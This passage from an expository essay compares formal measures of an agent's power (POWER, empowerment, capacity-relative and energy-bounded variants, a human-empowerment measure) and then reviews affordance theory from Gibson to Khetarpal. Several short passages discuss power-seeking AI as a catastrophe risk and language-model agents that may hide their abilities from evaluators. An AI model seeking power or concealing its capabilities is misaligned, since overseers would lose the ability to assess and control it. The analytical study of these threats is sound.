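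The best counterargument is that concern about catastrophe doesn't require confidence that agents will seek power. Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Power also becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't defer to each other, since an agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. And if developers can't be confident before deployment that training has removed a tendency to seek power, they have reason for caution even if many agents would turn out to be harmless.

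This reply lowers the standard of proof, but it still requires evidence about the goals that training produces, and Tarsney doesn't claim that those goals are close to random. A measure of power can identify the situations in which a badly chosen goal would be most dangerous, but estimating how likely such goals are requires tests of trained systems.

### Stronger guarantees, fewer comparisons

The original two-halls example, without the off switch, shows what is lost with each ordering. Its eight positions (the fork, two halls and five rooms) make 28 pairs. If only the final room counts as an outcome, the orderings compare as follows.

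| Ordering | Chance that a random agent chooses the more powerful position | Pairs in which one position has more power |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted inclusion | At least 50% | 18, with the other 10 tied |
| Inclusion | More than 50% | 12 |
| Interiority | 100% | 0 |

Permuted inclusion ranks the fork above the right hall, the right hall above the left, and both halls above any room. Inclusion ranks the fork above everything else and each hall above its own rooms, but it doesn't rank one hall above the other. Interiority ranks nothing, because moving from a hall to the fork doesn't help an agent that could already reach its favorite room.

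Interiority is better suited to comparing how reliably an agent can act. Suppose the agent at the fork ended up in a random room one time in ten, whatever it chose. Repairing this fault would improve its prospects for every goal except those that value the rooms equally, so interiority would rank the repaired fork above the faulty one.

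## Should the measure be limited to what the agent itself is able to do?

POWER and empowerment are both calculated as if the agent chooses well, even when it cannot know which choice is good. As Turner and colleagues point out, POWER is therefore calculated as if a lottery player would pick the winning ticket.

The argument works best with scratch cards, because the winning card is already in the shop. Suppose a shop has 100,000 cards and one of them wins. The optimal policy for a customer who wants to win is to ask for that card, which always succeeds. If the shop instead sold 100,000 tickets and drew the winner afterwards, even an optimal policy would win only one time in 100,000, and POWER would reflect those odds. POWER therefore accounts for chance events that follow the agent's choice, but not for the agent's ignorance of facts that are already settled.

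### The best policy the agent knows

Turner and colleagues propose a version of POWER for agents that don't know everything. They add a function called pol, which takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows for that goal. The new measure is

POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[V_pol(s′, γ)]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches at the next step, and V_pol is the value it gets from there by following the policy that pol returned. The calculation is the same as for ordinary POWER, except that it scores each goal by how well the agent's own policy for that goal does in the real environment. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

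In the two-halls example, an agent that can't tell the right hall's million doors apart has to open one at random, whatever its goal. It will almost certainly end up in the fifth room, and its expected reward averages 1/2, the same as in a dead end. The left hall's doors have labels, so the agent can still pick the better of two rooms there. The scores below assume uniform rewards and a far-sighted agent.

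| Position | Agent that knows every door | Agent that can't tell the right hall's doors apart |
|---|---|---|
| Left hall | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right hall | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Fork | 5/6 | 3/4 |

Going right is the more power-seeking action for an agent that knows every door, but the ranking of the halls reverses for an agent that doesn't.

An agent at the fork can raise its power score without moving, by learning about the environment. An agent that knows nothing about the environment acts at random and scores 1/2, the same as an agent already shut in a room. Once it has learned everything except which doors lead to the third and fourth rooms, it can choose among the other three rooms and scores 3/4. With full knowledge, it can choose among all five and scores 5/6.

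Empowerment has the same flaw as ordinary POWER, as we saw when the right hall scored 1.58 bits. Anthony (2017) says in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* that empowerment requires a "God view" of the world, because calculating it uses the probability of every outcome for every possible sequence of moves.

Anthony adds that empowerment can also be calculated with an imperfect model of the world, such as the agent's own. But the measure then counts power that the agent falsely believes it has. If the agent is sure that door 7 leads to the third room and door 8 to the fourth, its empowerment in the right hall is 1.58 bits under its model, even if both doors really lead to the fifth. Capacity-relative POWER avoids this mistake because it uses the agent's beliefs to determine which policy the agent follows, but the real environment to determine where that policy leads.

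The definition allows pol to be any function from goals to policies, though, so someone still has to do the hardest part, which is deciding what the agent knows how to do.

### Lucky success and knowing how

Philosophers have long distinguished ability from lucky success. Kenny (1975), in *Will, Freedom and Power*, describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life but doesn't have the ability to hit it. Kenny also describes someone choosing from a pack of cards without seeing their faces. She is able to pick a card that is either red or black, but she isn't able to pick a red card on request, or a black one.

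In both examples, ability breaks rules that hold for possibility. Whatever happens was possible, and if it is possible that a card is red or black, then it is possible that it is red or possible that it is black. A reachable state is one that is possible for the agent, so a count of reachable states follows these rules and includes the darts player hitting the bull.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), by the logicians Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, uses a stricter definition, under which a group of agents can achieve a result only if it has a strategy that guarantees the result whatever everyone else does. Under this definition, an agent can't roll a six with a fair die, since no way of rolling guarantees one, but it can still reach the third room, because one of the million doors guarantees it.

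Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004), in *Agents that Know How to Play*, therefore bring in what the agent knows. Their work separates three claims:

1. Some strategy works.
2. The agent knows that some strategy works.
3. There is some strategy that the agent knows will work.

Suppose the agent knows how many doors in the right hall lead to each room, but not which ones. There are about a trillion ways to place the two special doors. In every arrangement some door leads to the third room, so the agent knows that a winning choice exists. But no single door leads there in every arrangement, so the agent doesn't know which door will work. When people say that someone can get into a room, they usually mean that the person knows which choice will work.

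That claim is too strict because it requires certainty. A basketball player who makes 80% of her free throws is able to make them, even though she might miss the next one. Capacity-relative POWER handles such cases better because it uses expected rewards, so an 80% chance of success counts for more than a 20% chance and less than certainty.

An agent may be unable to do something because it lacks the opportunity, the skill or the knowledge. The trained tennis player has the skill to serve but is miles from any court. The darts player has a board in front of him but lacks the skill. The agent in the right hall could easily open the door but lacks the knowledge. Affordances likewise depend on both the agent and its surroundings.

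The usual measures already cover opportunity, because the state includes whether the agent has a racquet and a court. They can also cover skill if the modeller puts it into the transition probabilities, for example by letting the action "aim at the bullseye" succeed 2% of the time. Knowledge is harder to include, because the modeller has to either limit the policies, as in capacity-relative POWER, or average over all the states the agent can't rule out, as in the context-free version of empowerment.

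### Limits on memory and energy

Anthony explores a different limit, on how many action sequences an agent can keep in mind, and calls the result "impoverished empowerment". The agent works out where every short sequence leads. It then groups sequences with similar outcomes and keeps one from each group, preferring those that contribute most to its empowerment.

In one test, an agent in a grid world with four possible moves considered all 4,096 six-move sequences and kept four, each leading to a square that no other sequence reached. When Anthony added a 5% chance that each move would be replaced by a random one, the agent chose destinations that were farther apart, so that a random move was less likely to turn one plan into another.

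The same method lets an agent plan much further ahead. To look 15 moves ahead, the agent considers all sequences of five moves, keeps 16 of them, extends each by another five moves, and repeats. It examines 33,792 sequences instead of about a billion. The limit therefore saves computation, and it may also describe more realistically how an animal plans.

But a limit on memory doesn't solve the lottery problem. An agent in the right hall that could remember only three doors would keep the door to the third room, the door to the fourth, and one of the 999,998 doors to the fifth. It would still score 1.58 bits. The method discards redundant options and keeps rare ones, so in a lottery it would keep the winning ticket. The agent also needs to know where every door leads before it can choose which three to remember.

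Energy is another possible limit. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, define empowerment under an energy budget:

E(B) = max I(A; O), with average energy cost at most B

A is still the sequence of actions and O the final observation. The maximum is now taken only over probability distributions of A whose average cost is within the budget.

For example, suppose a robot can either pull a heavy lever, which uses 10 joules and always lights a lamp, or do nothing, which uses no energy and leaves the lamp off. To get a full bit of empowerment, it has to pull the lever half the time, using 5 joules on average. If its average energy use is limited to less than that, it has to pull the lever less often.

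| Average energy budget | Share of the time it pulls the lever | Empowerment | Bits per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 joules | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.20 |
| 2.5 joules | 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.32 |
| 1 joule | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 |
| 0.01 joules | 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1.14 |

In the last column, the robot looks most efficient when it hardly ever acts. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that such ratios depend heavily on how one treats actions that use little or no energy. They recommend reporting the whole curve, along with the energy the system uses when idle.

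The budget is also an average, so a robot with a budget of 1 joule can still use 10 joules now and then. A robot with 1 joule left in its battery can't pull the lever, so its empowerment is zero. A strict cap on energy would describe that robot better.

Takahashi and Hayashi also fix the resolution at which they tell outcomes apart. If a robot can place its arm anywhere along a metre, it has 100 distinguishable positions (6.6 bits) at a resolution of one centimetre and 1,000 (10 bits) at one millimetre. A comparison between two robots therefore has to use the same resolution.

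None of this captures what an agent knows. Takahashi and Hayashi say their measure describes what the body and its surroundings allow, and that any particular controller may achieve less. If every door in the right hall takes the same effort to open, an energy budget doesn't distinguish the door to the third room from the others. The basic limits of physics are even less restrictive. At room temperature they set a scale of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, far beyond what existing machines achieve.

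### Measuring what people can actually achieve

The most developed measure that accounts for an agent's limits was designed for human power. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* because they want AI systems to protect and increase that power. Their measure starts from a model of how a person would behave if she had a given goal. The model includes the mistakes she would make and what she expects others to do.

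A goal is a set of states, and the person attains it by getting into one of them. Her capability C for a goal is 1 if she has already attained it. Otherwise it is the expected value of C at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1, and it is 0 if the process ends before she attains the goal. This makes C the probability that she attains the goal, reduced for delay. Her power is then

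I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals g that she might have. The exponent ζ has to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits of power.

If the five rooms are the goals and we ignore delay, a person who knows every door has 1 bit of power in the left hall and 1.58 bits in the right, the same as her empowerment. If she can't tell the right hall's doors apart, she still has 1 bit in the left hall but about 0 in the right. Her chance of reaching the third room when she wants to is one in a million, which contributes almost nothing to the sum.

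Most of the formula follows from seven requirements, which Heitzig and Potham call axioms:

1. Power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are.
2. Power rises continuously as any goal becomes more attainable.
3. If a goal is equally attainable in two states, it doesn't affect which state ranks higher.
4. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.
5. Making an already likelier goal more attainable, at the equal expense of a less likely one, increases power.
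6. Delaying every goal equally doesn't change how states rank.
7. If a person acts in two settings that don't affect each other, her power in the two together is the sum of her power in each.

The requirements for C are less decisive and leave several possible forms. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

The fifth axiom is open to question. Suppose one person can attain one goal for certain and a second goal never, while another person has a 50% chance of attaining whichever of the two she wants. If each person is equally likely to want either goal, both succeed half the time on average. But with ζ = 2, the first person's sum is 1 and the second's is 0.5. The axiom favors the first person for her reliability, even though she may not want the only goal she can attain.

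The first axiom does not solve the problem of trivial differences. A dial that controls nothing still adds to a person's power if the list of goals includes the dial's positions.

### When more options leave a person with less power

When the measure accounts for human error, adding options can reduce a person's power, which cannot happen with empowerment. Suppose a person picks from a menu of k options and is 20 times as likely to choose the one she wants as any other single option. Her chance of getting what she wants is then 20/(20 + k − 1). With ζ = 2, her power is the logarithm of k times the square of that chance, which rises until k = 19 and then falls.

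| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 bits | 6.64 bits |

Her power is highest with 19 options and falls after that, because each extra option makes a mistake more likely. The values in the empowerment column keep rising because they are calculated as if she makes no mistakes. An AI system that maximized her empowerment would offer as many options as it could, while one that used Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop at about 19.

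The same reasoning can lead a system to ask for confirmation. In one example, a person can order either of two actions, and each time she gives or confirms an order there is a 10% chance that she picks the wrong one. If the system obeys at once, her capability for the outcome she wants is 0.89, after a small discount for delay. If it asks her to confirm once and starts again when the answers disagree, her capability rises to 0.96. Asking her to confirm twice would lower it slightly, because the extra delay would reduce it more than the extra accuracy would raise it.

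These results depend on how accurate the model of the person is. The menu calculation assumes that every added option is equally distracting, but a million names in alphabetical order are easier to search than a thousand in no order. If the system estimates that the wanted option is only 5 times as likely to be her choice as another, it will offer 4 options instead of 19, and her power will be 1.60 bits instead of 2.40. A system that underestimates people in this way would reduce their options while calculating that it was helping them.

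Heitzig and Potham also warn that convenient but inaccurate models of human behavior could lead to wishful thinking, and that a system might give people false beliefs about one another if this made those people's goals easier to attain. So far they have analyzed only small theoretical examples and leave tests in realistic environments to later work.

To add up the power of several people, they use a formula that favors those who have least:

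P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. With ξ = 2, no gain to three people with 1 bit each can make up for a fourth person losing her last bit of power. Applying the formula to people with different skills again depends on the model. Two people in the same room can have different amounts of power if only one can read the labels on the doors.

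### A date and a budget

An agent's abilities change as it learns, so a score that depends on them needs a date. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent with a simulator of its environment, where it can try doors without getting stuck behind them. If it has tried a fraction q of the doors in the right hall, it has a probability of about q of having found the door to the third room, and likewise for the fourth. Its average POWER in the right hall is then about

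1/2 + q/3 − q²/12

An agent that tries one door per second makes the following progress.

| Practice | Doors tried | POWER in the right hall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 0.53 |
| 3 days | 259,200 | 0.58 |
| 6.8 days | about 586,000 | 0.67 |
| 11.6 days | 1,000,000 | 0.75 |

After a little under seven days, the right hall overtakes the left. Someone who measured the agent at the start and relied on the result a week later would rank the halls in the wrong order. In Turner and colleagues' own version, there are so many doors that no realistic amount of practice would help. Practice without a simulator could also do harm. Anthony points out that an agent may have to test an unfamiliar option to learn what it does, and the result may be irreversible.

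It is also unclear whether the measure should count abilities that an agent doesn't have yet but could acquire. Someone who doesn't know a phone number but has a directory can find it in a minute, and most people would say she is able to make the call. Similarly, if an agent at the fork knows how to use the simulator and has two weeks before it must choose, it already knows a policy that will get it into any room, which is to practise first and then open the right door, but it knows no such policy if it has to choose in the next ten seconds.

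To define a capacity-relative score, we therefore have to specify how much time, computation, energy and help the agent can use. A note identifying the right door could replace eleven days of practice, so the list of available tools matters as much as the time limit. The more of these resources we allow, the closer the score gets to ordinary POWER.

### Limits that are too tight

At the other extreme, if we counted only what the agent will actually do, the measure would no longer describe power. Suppose pol returned the agent's actual policy whatever goal we drew. The agent's behavior would not depend on the goal, so with independent, uniform rewards it would score 1/2 at the fork, in either hall and in every room, and the measure would not distinguish between these states. We would be repeating the Megarian mistake of equating what an agent can do with what it does.

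Another measure, from Catenacci Volpi and Polani's *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, counts only mixes of actions that do well enough, on average, at the agent's current task. The agent can lose power gradually as the required average rises. Suppose an agent in the left hall has a task that is worth 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. If its average has to be at least 0.5, it can choose each room half the time and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the average has to be at least 0.9, it has 0.47 bits, and if it has to be 1, it has none. The agent can still open the second door just as easily, but the measure doesn't count an option that the task rules out.

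Catenacci Volpi and Polani designed this measure to find agents that keep their options open while doing a job, and it suits that purpose. It would be misleading as a measure of ability, because an agent may have abilities it doesn't use, just as an employee who always obeys instructions still has the keys to the building.

To avoid this problem, pol has to describe what the agent would do if it had goals it doesn't have. This is fairly easy to imagine for a person, since people often take on new goals without learning new skills. It is less clear for a machine trained on one task. We could give it new instructions or retrain it for the new goal, but retraining might also teach it new things. The two methods could give very different scores for the same machine, so anyone reporting a score has to say which method they used.

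### Planning for the worst case

The strongest argument for leaving out the agent's limits is about safety. For any goal, the best policy an agent knows can't do better than an optimal one, so ordinary POWER can never be lower than the capacity-relative version. If an assessor shows that an agent would have little power even if it knew everything, she doesn't need to find out what it knows. This helps when agents learn quickly or may hide what they can do. Evaluators of language-model agents, for instance, can't always tell whether a failed test shows a lack of ability.

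However, an upper bound on each position's score doesn't show which of two positions is safer. An assessor who used ordinary POWER to decide where to put an untrustworthy agent would choose the left hall, because it scores 2/3 and the right hall scores 3/4. But if the agent couldn't tell the doors apart, it would have more control over where it ended up in the left hall than in the right.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For any computer, some policy has the agent type the correct password on the first attempt, even if the agent doesn't know it. If assessors counted such policies, no lock would reduce an agent's measured power by much, and a prisoner who could reach the keypad on the cell door would be rated as nearly free.

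Cryptographers plan for the worst case but still assume that attackers have limits. They assume that an attacker knows how the cipher works and has far more computing power than anyone is likely to have, but not that the attacker will guess the key by luck. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker who guessed a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Designers therefore treat the cipher as secure against guessing, even though one of the guesses would be correct.

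The same approach would suit the two halls. An assessor could credit the agent with any door it might find in a thousand times its expected practice time. In the million-door hall, an agent expected to practise for only twenty minutes would then get credit for the two special doors, because a thousand times that is about two weeks, which is long enough to find them. In the version with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions, the special doors would still contribute nothing. The assessor would have to justify the factor of a thousand, which she could do with evidence about how fast such agents learn.

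Even a well-chosen limit leaves out what the agent might do by accident. A toddler in a control room full of unlabelled buttons isn't able to shut down the power station, in the sense that she couldn't do it if she wanted to. But she might still shut it down by pressing buttons at random, so the operators have good reason to keep her out.

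## How do affordance theories decide which actions are possible?

A 60 cm gap between two parked cars is wide enough for a child but too narrow for an adult in a wheelchair. Psychologists who study affordances describe surroundings by what a particular animal could do in them. To decide which actions are possible for that animal, they start with its body instead of a list of states or goals.

The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), made up the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". His basic example is the ground. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A pond affords support to a water bug but not to a horse. People can sit on a surface that supports them if it is also knee-high, but knee height is lower for a child than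 for an adult. Gibson concluded that we can't measure an affordance as a physicist would measure a surface, because the measurement has to relate the surface to the animal.

### Possibilities that nobody needs or notices

Gibson developed the idea in response to the Gestalt psychologists, who held that people see a thing's value as immediately as its color. One of them, Kurt Koffka, said that a postbox "invites" the mailing of a letter only when the observer has one to post, because the observer's need gives the postbox this character. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords letter-mailing to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal system. Someone without a letter may feel no attraction to the postbox but could still use it. Likewise, an apple affords eating even to someone who has just had lunch.

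Affordances don't depend on correct perception either. In an experiment Gibson describes, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk extended a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop and tested infants who could crawl. Many patted the glass but wouldn't go out on it, although it would have held them. Adults make the opposite mistake when they walk into a closed glass door. Gibson also allowed for affordances that no animal has used. He defined a niche as a set of affordances, and thought there might be niches that no species yet occupies.

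This view avoids the Megarian mistake because it counts an action as possible even when the agent doesn't take it. But it also counts actions that the agent could get right only by luck. In the two-halls example, the one unlabelled door to the third room seems to afford entry to that room even though the agent can't tell it from the other doors, just as a covered pit affords falling in.

Gibson was more interested in how animals detect affordances than in whether affordances exist. In *Information is where you find it*, Warren states Gibson's idea as the hypothesis that for every property of the environment an animal can perceive, some pattern of stimulation, however complex, specifies it. One of Warren's examples is the narwhal, an Arctic whale that has to find gaps in the sea ice to breathe. Water under newly formed ice is saltier, and the male's tusk has open channels that respond to salt.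 When researchers ran saltier water over the tusks of six males, the animals' heart rates rose by 15%. Warren takes this as evidence that narwhals can use salinity to detect whether they can get through the surface. No such pattern distinguishes the doors in the right hall, so the agent there has nothing to detect.

### Measuring stairs in leg lengths

William Warren had earlier run the first experiments designed to study affordances. In *Perceiving affordances* (1984), he asked whether people judge stairs in centimeters or in proportion to their own bodies. He showed two groups of men, one averaging about 164 cm tall and the other about 190 cm, pictures of stairs whose risers (the vertical parts of the steps) differed in height. Each man judged whether he could climb the stairs in the normal way, without using his hands or knees.

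Warren compared these judgments with a model of the leg's mechanics, which implied that the highest climbable riser is 0.88 times a person's leg length. He calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height, according to *Climbability*, a page from the University of Oklahoma's health sciences campus. The tall men judged higher steps climbable than the short men did, but both groups put the limit close to 0.88 of leg length.

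In a second experiment, Warren measured how much energy people used on a stairmill, a moving staircase with adjustable steps. Short and tall climbers both used the least energy for a given climb when the riser was about 0.26 of leg length. In a third experiment, he asked people which stairs looked most comfortable, and they preferred risers close to that fraction of their leg length. The two ratios give the following heights.

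| Leg length | Highest climbable riser | Riser that costs least energy |
|---|---|---|
| 75 cm | 66 cm | 20 cm |
| 85 cm | 75 cm | 22 cm |
| 95 cm | 84 cm | 25 cm |

The boundary between climbable and unclimbable stairs, measured in centimeters, varies with leg length. A 70 cm step is too high for someone with 75 cm legs but not for someone with 85 cm legs. If we divide the height of the step by the length of the leg, the same boundary works for both. The energy results also show how much effort each possible action takes, which a list of possible actions leaves out. Someone with 85 cm legs can climb both 22 cm steps and 70 cm steps, but the 70 cm steps would soon tire her.

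The experiment mainly supports a claim about perception, because Warren compared the men's judgments with a mechanical model, not with a record of which steps they managed to climb. Later researchers found that leg length doesn't predict the highest step older adults can climb unless the model also accounts for weaker, stiffer legs. When Leonard Mark (1987) had people wear blocks under their feet, which effectively lengthened their legs, their judgments of what they could climb soon adapted.

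The boundary is also less definite than a single ratio suggests. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define it in very different ways, which makes their studies hard to compare. Suppose a person can climb a 75 cm step every time, an 80 cm step half the time, and an 85 cm step one time in twenty. Her limit is 85 cm if we count the highest step she ever climbs, 80 cm if she has to succeed half the time, and 75 cm if she has to succeed every time. The first definition is like counting every state an agent can reach with positive probability.

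Changing the surroundings can change these limits as much as changing the body. Gibson observed that people have cut, levelled and paved the land to alter what it affords them, and have made life harder for most other animals in the process. Stairs similarly help someone who can walk to get up a slope, but block someone in a wheelchair who could have used a ramp. Some affordances belong to groups. For example, two people may be able to carry a heavy sofa together that neither could carry alone.

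### Does the affordance belong to the step, the climber or both?

Gibson called an affordance "equally a fact of the environment and a fact of behavior", which leaves open what kind of thing it is. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a rereading of his chapter, acknowledges that psychologists still argue about this. To compare the main answers, suppose Ann has 85 cm legs and comes to a 70 cm step. The step is 0.82 times her leg length, so she can climb it.

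Michael Turvey and colleagues (1981) held that affordances are dispositions of the environment. The step's disposition of being climbable pairs with a disposition of Ann's, her ability to climb. They called the animal's disposition an "effectivity". Climbing happens when the two come together in the right conditions. This explains how a step can be climbable when nobody is on it. Most experimental work on affordances has followed this account. *Scarantino (2003) "Affordances Explained"* (2016), a blog post by an ecological psychologist, defends it, arguing that it makes affordances real before any animal interacts with them.

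The usual objection is that dispositions work too automatically. Salt is soluble, so it always dissolves when someone drops it into fresh water. If Ann's ability worked in the same way, she would climb every climbable step she met. Abilities can also fail in good conditions. Ann may trip on a step that she is able to climb. Turvey's supporters can answer the first point by including Ann's decision to climb among the conditions, and the second by accepting that success is only probable.

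Anthony Chemero (2003) proposed instead that affordances are relations between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings. Being taller than someone is also a relation, because it depends on both people's heights rather than being a property of either person alone. If Ann breaks her leg, the step stays the same but no longer affords climbing to her, because the relation has changed.

Critics reply that relational accounts depart from Gibson, who wrote that an object offers what it does because of what it is. *Scarantino (2003) "Affordances Explained"* treats this as a decisive objection. Relational accounts also face a more practical difficulty in explaining learning. A baby who can't climb yet doesn't stand in the required relation to the stairs, so it's hard to see how she could notice that they are climbable and start practising. But the blog post acknowledges that the dispositional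 account has a similar gap if it counts only abilities that the animal already has. The post suggests that the stairs have the same property all along, and that we might not call it an affordance until the baby can climb.

Thomas Stoffregen (2003) argued that affordances are properties of the system made up of the animal and its environment. The ratio of 0.82 is a property of Ann and the step together, not of either alone. This view fits Warren's results well, and it implies that Ann can perceive what she can do without first perceiving the step and her body separately and combining them.

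It is hard to say what the system includes. If Ann flies to another continent, it is unclear whether she and the step still form a system, and so whether the step still affords her anything. If they form a system however far apart they are, then Ann forms a system with every step in the world. The account also fits badly with Gibson's unoccupied niches, which are affordances without an animal.

These disagreements make little difference for most practical purposes. Turvey, Chemero and Stoffregen would all say that Ann can climb the step and that someone with 75 cm legs can't. They disagree mainly about what exists when the animal is absent or hasn't yet learned the skill. A measure of an agent's power is always defined for a particular agent, so it is compatible with any of these accounts. But whoever defines the measure must specify the circumstances in which the agent acts and how reliably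 the agent has to succeed.

### When almost everything is possible

Affordances can become uninformative in the same way as measures of power. Gibson notes that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum. A person can also throw a phone across the room or crawl under a chair. Gibson thought that every surface affords benefit or injury to someone. So we learn very little from being told that a thing affords some action or other, just as we learn little from being told that an action is instrumental to some goal.

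The philosopher Andrea Scarantino found a deeper problem in *Affordances Explained* (2003). Unless we state the background conditions, almost anything affords almost any action, and nobody could list every condition that might matter. A lake affords walking on if it freezes, and a brick wall affords walking through if someone first knocks a hole in it. Other conditions take affordances away. For example, a staircase doesn't afford climbing if it is on fire.

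Scarantino treats affordances as dispositions, and borrows a test from the philosopher Stephen Mumford. To say that a glass is fragile is to say, among other things, that it would break if someone hit it hard enough. That conditional is part of what "fragile" means. It is also true that if someone correctly counted the sides of a triangle, she would get three, but this only follows from what "triangular" means and isn't part of the definition. An affordance passes the test if its meaning includes a conditional of the right kind. For actions that achieve a goal, Scarantino's conditional is roughly as follows:

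At time t, if background circumstances C held, then if the organism chose the goal, it would achieve it with probability p.

He proposes that C be the normal ecological circumstances. He adds that we need a way to tell when circumstances are no longer normal. Otherwise, if Ann failed to climb the step, we couldn't tell whether the step was unclimbable for her or something unusual had interfered, and anyone could defend a false claim about affordances by blaming the conditions.

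This rules out the wall that someone might knock through, but "normal" is still vague. A frozen lake is normal in Finland in January but not in July. During a postal strike, Gibson's postbox affords letter-mailing in normal circumstances but not in the present ones. To know what a person can do this afternoon, we need the actual circumstances. Normal circumstances are more useful for comparing postboxes in general.

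Scarantino also limits which abilities count. They have to be current, so someone who could learn to ride a unicycle but hasn't yet doesn't have the ability in his sense. They also have to be reliable, which excludes a learner who stays on one time in ten. *Scarantino (2003) "Affordances Explained"* acknowledges that it doesn't say how high p, the probability of success, has to be, and leaves the matter to experiments. But experiments can only measure how often someone succeeds. Whether one success in ten is enough depends on why we are asking. That rate may be too low to call someone a unicyclist, but high enough to worry about if the person is a burglar trying to open safes.

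Even without an exact threshold, the conditional handles the case of the unlabelled doors. It concerns what would happen if the agent chose a goal, not if it made a particular movement, such as opening the door that happens to lead to the third room. An agent that chose the goal of entering that room would almost never succeed. Scarantino's restriction therefore excludes success by luck, as do accounts of ability that require know-how, whereas Gibson's description of affordances seemed to allow it.

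Scarantino also distinguishes things an organism does, such as climbing, from things that happen to it, such as falling off. A cliff may afford both. Gibson counted both as affordances because he wanted the term to cover dangers as well as opportunities. A knife, for example, affords cutting if someone holds it by the handle and being cut if she grabs the blade.

The distinction matters because only things that an agent can do on purpose should count towards its power. A person who walks along a cliff in the dark gains no power from the danger of falling. If we counted every affordance, a house full of loose wires and broken stairs would give its owner more power than a safe one. Going over the cliff counts for a diver who jumps into deep water, but not for a hiker who slips off the same spot.

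Some actions depend on much more than the agent and the object. In Scarantino's example, whether a fielder can catch a baseball depends mostly on the ball's flight and the fielder's speed, but whether a hit ball affords scoring also depends on the rules of the game. Similarly, Gibson's postbox affords mailing a letter only if there is a postal system. Scarantino warns against trying to explain everything people do by their perception of affordances, since scoring a run takes more than seeing what the ball's flight makes possible.

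### Actions that attract an agent

*Affordances can invite behavior* (2012), by Rob Withagen and colleagues, argues that only a few of the many actions possible in a place attract the animal. The paper calls these attractions invitations. A bridge affords both crossing and jumping off, but most people feel drawn only to cross. This view brings back part of Koffka's idea, but adds it to Gibson's affordances instead of replacing them.

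According to Withagen and colleagues, invitations depend on several aspects of the relationship between an animal and its environment. Later writers have stressed goals, habits and culture as well as the body. This makes invitations useful for predicting behavior. For example, a chair affords a tired visitor many actions, but it is a good guess that he will sit on it.

Following Donald Norman's *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), designers often use "affordance" to mean roughly what a thing appears to invite people to do. A handle on a push-only door appears to afford pulling, so people pull it, although the door doesn't afford opening that way. A good designer would replace the handle with a flat plate, which would make the right action more obvious without changing which way the door opens.

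Invitations narrow what an agent is likely to do without limiting what it could do. Suppose a hotel guest could climb out of her window onto a low roof, but normally has no wish to. If a fire starts in the corridor, the climb becomes attractive, though it was possible all along. If we measured her abilities by counting invitations, we would wrongly conclude that she gained a new ability when the fire started.

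The mistake is more serious when the action is harmful. Most drivers never feel drawn to steer onto a crowded pavement, but town planners put up bollards because a car makes it possible and a few drivers might try it. A planner who counted only the actions that attract the typical driver would see no need for bollards.

Noticing is a harder case than attraction, because an agent can't deliberately use something it doesn't know about. Suppose the hotel also has a fire exit behind a curtain. A guest who knows about the exit but would rather use the stairs can still leave through it. A guest who has never seen it might find it if she tried to get out, and then Scarantino's conditional would count it as a way out for her. If the smoke would overcome her before she thought to look behind the curtain, the exit wouldn't count, even though the door is unlocked and she is strong enough to open it.

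## Can affordances be turned into a measure of power?

In Scarantino's conditional, an agent that chose a goal would achieve it with probability p, but he doesn't say how high p has to be. In *What can I do here?*, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) define a similar idea for Markov decision processes, with an explicit threshold. They wanted to help AI agents plan faster, but their definition is precise enough to try as a measure of power.

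### Intents and tolerances

The starting point is an intent, which is the outcome an action is supposed to have. The agent doesn't need to want that outcome. A coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent with an upset stomach, because the agent could still make some.

Formally, the intent I_a assigns to each state s a probability distribution over the states that action a is meant to lead to. The distribution it really leads to is P(·|s, a). The pair of state s and action a is an affordance if

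d(I_a(s), P(·|s, a)) ≤ ε

Here d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1.

Suppose a switch is meant to light a lamp and works nine times in ten. The distance is ½ × (|1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1|) = 0.1, so flipping the switch is an affordance at any tolerance of 0.1 or more. In a grid, stepping left is an affordance in most squares but not beside the left wall, where the agent would stay put and the distance would be 1.

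When the intent is a single state, the distance is 1 minus the probability of reaching it, so 1 − ε corresponds to Scarantino's p. At ε = 0, the action has to succeed every time. With ε just below 1, almost any positive probability is enough, which is close to the definition of a reachable state. At ε = 1, as Khetarpal and colleagues note, any action satisfies any intent, so the definition excludes nothing.

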